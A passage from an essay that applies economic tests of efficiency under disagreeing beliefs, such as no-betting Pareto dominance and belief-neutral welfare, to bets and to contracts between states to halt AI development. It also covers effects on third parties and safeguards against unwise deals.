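In the full paper of the same title, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) allow that the two bettors might have enjoyed the bet enough to justify its cost, and suggest asking them. If each man bet because he expected to win, an outsider can tell that at least one was overconfident without knowing what is in the pillow.

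### Two tests for a real gain

The no-betting test, from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, has two conditions:

- everyone involved expects to gain, according to their own beliefs;
- there is at least one set of probabilities under which, if they all shared it, every one of them would still expect to gain.

A deal passes the test if both parties would gain on average under some shared belief, even one that neither holds and that lies outside the range between their estimates. The test therefore allows plenty of disagreement. Suppose an entrepreneur gives her start-up a 90% chance of success, and an investor who gives it 30% puts in $1 million for half of the profit. The investor would gain $4.5 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails, so he profits on average if the chance of success is above about 18%. The entrepreneur risks none of her own money, so she gains on average at any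 chance above zero. The deal passes because both gain on average at any chance above about 18%.

The belief-neutral test, from Brunnermeier and colleagues, judges everyone's prospects by the same belief, and repeats this for every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, including each party's own belief at the extremes. An outcome is inefficient if, under every average, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. It is efficient if there is no such alternative under any average. A simpler version adds up the parties' welfare and ranks one outcome above another if its total is at least as high under every average and higher under at least one.

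The pillow bet fails both tests. Stiglitz can expect to gain only if the chance of a natural filling is above 62.5%, and Wilson only if it is below 37.5%. No shared belief would let both men expect to gain, so the bet fails the no-betting test. It is also inefficient. Under Stiglitz's belief, the bet is worth $55 to him and costs Wilson $105. If Wilson instead paid him $55 and they left the pillow alone, Stiglitz would do equally well and Wilson would save $50. Under every other average of the two men's beliefs, some payment would likewise be better than the bet.

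The no-betting test does not count the bet as an improvement, but it does not rank leaving the pillow alone above the bet either, because both men preferred to bet. The belief-neutral test does rank leaving the pillow alone higher, which overrules both men. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic.

### Applying the tests to a promised halt

Suppose that in the opening example, the worried state pays 10 in advance for the promise of a halt that would cost the sceptic 100 and is worth V to the worried state. If both assign probability p to the halt being required, the sceptic expects to gain 10 − 100p and the worried state expects to gain V × p − 10.

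| Worth of the halt | Worried state gains if p is | Sceptic gains if p is | Joint gain at 1% | Joint gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | above 6.7% | below 10% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 60 | above 16.7% | below 10% | −0.4 | −8 |

If the halt is worth 150, both sides expect to gain from the deal at any shared probability between 6.7% and 10%. At 8%, for example, each expects to gain 2. The joint gain is also positive at every probability from 1% to 20%, so the deal passes both tests. If the halt is worth 60, no shared probability gives both sides an expected gain, and the joint gain is always negative, as in the pillow example.

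A deal that passes can still leave a party worse off for being wrong. Even with the halt worth 150, if the true chance of the trigger is 1%, the worried state has paid 10 for something worth 1.5 on average. If the chance is 20%, the sceptic has accepted 10 for a promise that costs it 20 on average.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proposes a stricter test that would rule this out. In its example, Ann is trading with Bill, and her father asks whether she is doing so in good faith, since if her beliefs are right, she ought to warn Bill to stay away. Under the paper's unanimity test, each party's expected gain must be positive under its own beliefs and under everyone else's. The deal fails because the sceptical state believes it is charging 10 for a promise worth only 1.5 to the buyer. No other price would pass, because the payment would have to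 be above 20 to compensate the sceptic if the worried state's 20% is right, and below 1.5 to benefit the worried state if the sceptic's 1% is right. A price could pass only if the halt were worth more than 2,000 to the buyer, twenty times what it costs the sceptic.

That seems too demanding for contracts between governments that know each other's views. The sceptic has not hidden anything, and the worried state would reject its advice. But the good-faith question matters if the sceptic's 1% estimate comes from test results it has kept to itself.

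### When the parties also disagree about the value of a halt

So far, both states have agreed on what the halt is worth. Suppose instead that the worried state values the halt at 150 because it sees a 15% risk of losing 1,000, while the sceptic puts that risk at 0.1%. The sceptic therefore expects the halt to cost 100 and save 1.

The belief-neutral test cannot rank this deal. The joint gain is 10 under the worried state's beliefs and about −1 under the sceptic's. Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a second pillow, which Bob is 90% sure contains poison. Removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100, so cutting it open is useful if Bob is right and wasteful if Joe is. They recommend that authorities leave people alone in such cases. The no-betting test is easier to satisfy, because the two states could share the worried state's view of the harm and an 8% chance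 of the trigger.

The no-betting test may be too easy to satisfy. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* notes that a failing deal will pass if one adds a possibility in which it brings everyone "eternal bliss", even if all the parties think that impossible. For instance, suppose a halt might give both states time to find a flaw that would otherwise destroy them. If that benefit is large enough, some shared belief will support the deal even if the halt is otherwise worth only 60. The belief-neutral test avoids this problem because it considers only averages of the parties' own beliefs, and if every party gives a possibility zero probability, so does every average. One defence of the no-betting test is that if one party is clearly wrong, both may be. That suspicion is reasonable for a technology with so little history, but allowing for it lets whoever lists the possibilities decide the result.

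Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who have no firm probabilities. Such people may have a good reason to trade because they share the same uncertainty about the odds, even if no single set of odds would justify the trade. The paper extends the test to people who judge each option by the worst of the probabilities they consider possible.

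### Doom bets and if-then commitments

The prepaid bet between Grilo and Colbourn would fail the no-betting test if both men had valued early and late money in the same way. But Colbourn thought early money for the campaign was worth more than twice as much as late money. If that is just a preference, he gains whatever the risk of doom, and the bet passes at every shared estimate of that risk below 40%, the highest Grilo could accept. But Colbourn wanted the money spent early because he thought catastrophe was close, and he would have had much less reason to hurry if he had shared Grilo's very low estimate. The bet therefore passes only if Colbourn would still have valued early money that highly at some risk below 40%.

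A bet of a few hundred dollars does almost no overall harm, whether or not it counts as a gain. With larger stakes, the risk itself becomes harmful. Suppose two people with $100,000 each stake $50,000 on what is really a coin toss. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, the bet is as bad for each of them as a certain loss of about $13,400.

An if-then commitment doesn't have to be a bet. Suppose two states promise to pause together if a dangerous capability appears. Each would lose 40 by pausing, and both agree that continuing would carry a 15% risk of losing 1,000, so each expects to gain 110 from the pause if the capability appears. A state that sees a 1% chance of that happening expects to gain 1.1 from the deal, and one that sees a 20% chance expects to gain 22. The deal passes all three tests. The states' disagreement about the chance doesn't create the gain,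 although it may affect how hard each works to get the deal signed.

The result changes if monitoring costs each state 10 from the start. The sceptic would then refuse unless the worried state paid it about 9, and at that price both would gain only if they shared a probability above about 17%. The deal still passes the no-betting test, but its joint value is negative at probabilities below about 9% and positive above that, so the belief-neutral test cannot rank it. If the sceptic doubts the harm as well as the trigger, it would make the commitment only for payment, as with the halt in the previous example.

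### The case for letting people trade on their beliefs

Some economists would not restrict such deals even if they fail every test. In *Challenges to A Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) considers two investors who know that they disagree only about the odds and want to trade anyway. He sees no convincing reason to stop them if nobody else is harmed. He was responding to a proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl for an agency that would approve financial products only if people were likely to use them more for hedging than for speculation.

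Duffie also doubts that beliefs can be separated from preferences. A worried state will pay up to 12 if it gives the trigger a 20% chance and values the halt at 60, or if it gives the trigger a 1% chance and values the halt at 1,200. In the first case it is making a pure bet with the sceptic, while in the second it is buying protection that both sides can agree is worth having. An observer who sees only the state's choices cannot tell the two cases apart.

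*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* gives a fair answer in principle, which is that people consult experts about probabilities, argue about them and revise them when evidence arrives, but rarely treat tastes that way. This distinction helps if the parties explain their reasoning, as the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration did, but it helps much less with a government that can gain by overstating V. A regulator can assign a pension fund a standard attitude to risk, but there is no standard figure for the value of halting an AI project, and choosing 60 or 150 determines whether the deal counts as a gain.

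Another of Duffie's examples is an investor who thinks the market is in a bubble when most people don't. A ban on trades based on belief would stop this investor from acting on an unpopular view that might be correct. People who feared AI catastrophe when few others did were in a similar position. A rule requiring them to agree on the odds with their opponents first would have prevented them from buying any promise that depended on the disagreement.

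Trading on disagreement can also produce useful information. Duffie credits derivatives markets with extensive benefits for hedging and price discovery, and Posner and Weyl agree that speculators' research can be valuable. Brunnermeier and colleagues model two traders, one of whom can pay to find out whether they face a risk worth sharing. Trading then reveals the answer to the other. If they agree on the odds, the information is worth exactly twice as much to the pair as to the trader who would buy it, so that trader may not bother. Disagreement raises the private reward, because a better-informed trader can bet more heavily, but it also lowers the social value of the information, because heavier betting makes both traders' wealth riskier. Moderate disagreement can therefore improve decisions about research, but strong disagreement can lead a trader to spend too much on it. A market in AI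 catastrophe bonds might benefit in the same way if investors paid for good safety evaluations.

Respect for people's judgement is a weaker argument for allowing these deals when people are deciding for others. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that the case for restrictions is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. Two pension funds that bet against each other cannot both serve their members well, and the members did not choose the beliefs behind the bet. A government that promises a halt, or pays for one, is in much the same position.

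Sometimes everyone's judgement about themselves is suspect. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe motorists who agree on the accident rate but are each sure that the accidents will happen to others, so none of them chooses to wear a seat belt. A law requiring seat belts can still pass the belief-neutral test, because every motorist's belief implies the same total number of injuries. Similarly, ten AI developers might agree that one of them will have a $10 billion accident, while each is certain that it will be somebody else. If a precaution costing $500 million each would prevent the accident, requiring it costs $5 billion and saves $10 billion, whichever developer's belief an official uses. The argument depends on agreement about the total harm, and people who disagree about AI catastrophe usually disagree about that too.

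### People who never signed

Duffie's argument from consent explicitly sets aside harm to third parties, and Forethought's case for early deals rests partly on nobody else being hurt. Contracts about AI will rarely meet that condition. A halt might save the lives of people in countries that took no part in the negotiations, or delay medicines that they need.

The no-betting test counts people as involved if a deal would affect them in any possible circumstance, whether or not they sign it. Suppose the two states make their contract for a payment of 10, and a halt would also help or harm the rest of the world:

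| Worth of the halt to the worried state | Effect of the halt on everyone else | Net value of a halt, after its cost of 100 | No-betting test | Joint welfare, compared with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +70 | +30 | Fails | Higher |
| 60 | 0 | −40 | Fails | Lower |
| 150 | +70 | +120 | Passes | Higher |
| 150 | −70 | −20 | Fails | Lower |

In the top row, the contract is a pure bet between the two states, but it benefits the world as long as the trigger has any chance of occurring. If the worried state later sold the promise back to the sceptic, both might be pleased, but everyone else would lose. In the bottom row, the two states really gain from each other, but they impose a larger loss on people they did not consult.

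The no-betting test gives every affected person a veto, since each must expect to gain. With billions of people affected, somebody will always object, so in practice nothing would pass. Adding up welfare avoids the veto, but it allows a large gain for some to outweigh the deaths of others, and someone has to choose the weights. Neither method replaces an institution that can represent outsiders when the contract is drafted. A modest improvement would be to let other affected countries join as parties, with a right to object if the signatories want to cancel a halt.

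Outsiders' interests also matter when a deal makes AI development easier. If a developer pays its main critic to stop opposing a risky project, the critic may be adequately compensated, but everyone else still bears the risk.

### Safeguards against unwise deals

Forethought worries that people will sign away enormous future resources before they are wise enough to judge the value of those resources. Its concern is with people who later realise that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time, rather than with people who accept a fair gamble and lose. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

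One proposed safeguard would let people sign only if they can show they understand the stakes. Forethought would ideally test for good judgement too, but notes that people already argue over where to set the bar for consent to organ donation or euthanasia. A strict test would exclude many people who want to sign. It would also do little about honest disagreement, which lasted through the Forecasting Research Institute's project even though each side understood the other's arguments.

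A cap on stakes does not require anyone to judge the parties' reasoning. Forethought gives the example of a rule that nobody may commit more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Such a rule limits the damage from a bad decision, but it restricts wise deals as much as foolish ones. Caps suit deals that divide wealth better than deals to halt a dangerous training programme, because stopping a tenth of the programme might provide no protection at all.

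Forethought's other main proposal is to cancel deals that were clearly misjudged when the parties made them. Courts already release people from contracts because of duress, certain mistakes or grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought would broaden these grounds, and suggests that the parties could agree to let a future AI model decide whether their deal was misjudged. It acknowledges that someone would have to choose the judge and the standard, and that a judge may struggle to tell a real mistake from regret. A voluntary clause would also not protect the people most likely to sign something reckless.

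Letting a party cancel for misjudgement is particularly awkward in a belief-contingent contract, because the contract exists only if one party thinks the other has misjudged the odds. If the trigger fires, the sceptical state could argue that its estimate of 1% was indefensible from the start. If the judge agrees, the worried state loses the halt just when it needs it. If the trigger never fires, the worried state could make the same argument about its estimate of 20% and ask for its money back. A workable clause would have to exclude errors about the disputed probability and cover only problems such as concealed test results or a party that did not understand what it was promising.

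The two states could reduce the need for cancellation by checking the deal before they sign. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* describes a regulator that asks the parties to present a single belief under which they would all gain, without having to reveal what they really think. The states could present 8% if the halt were worth 150, but if it were worth 60 they would have no such belief to present unless they changed the terms or exaggerated the halt's value. No regulator has authority over two great powers, so they would have to impose this check on themselves.

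A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken deals once they no longer needed them. Broad grounds for cancellation would give the stronger side a respectable excuse to do so.
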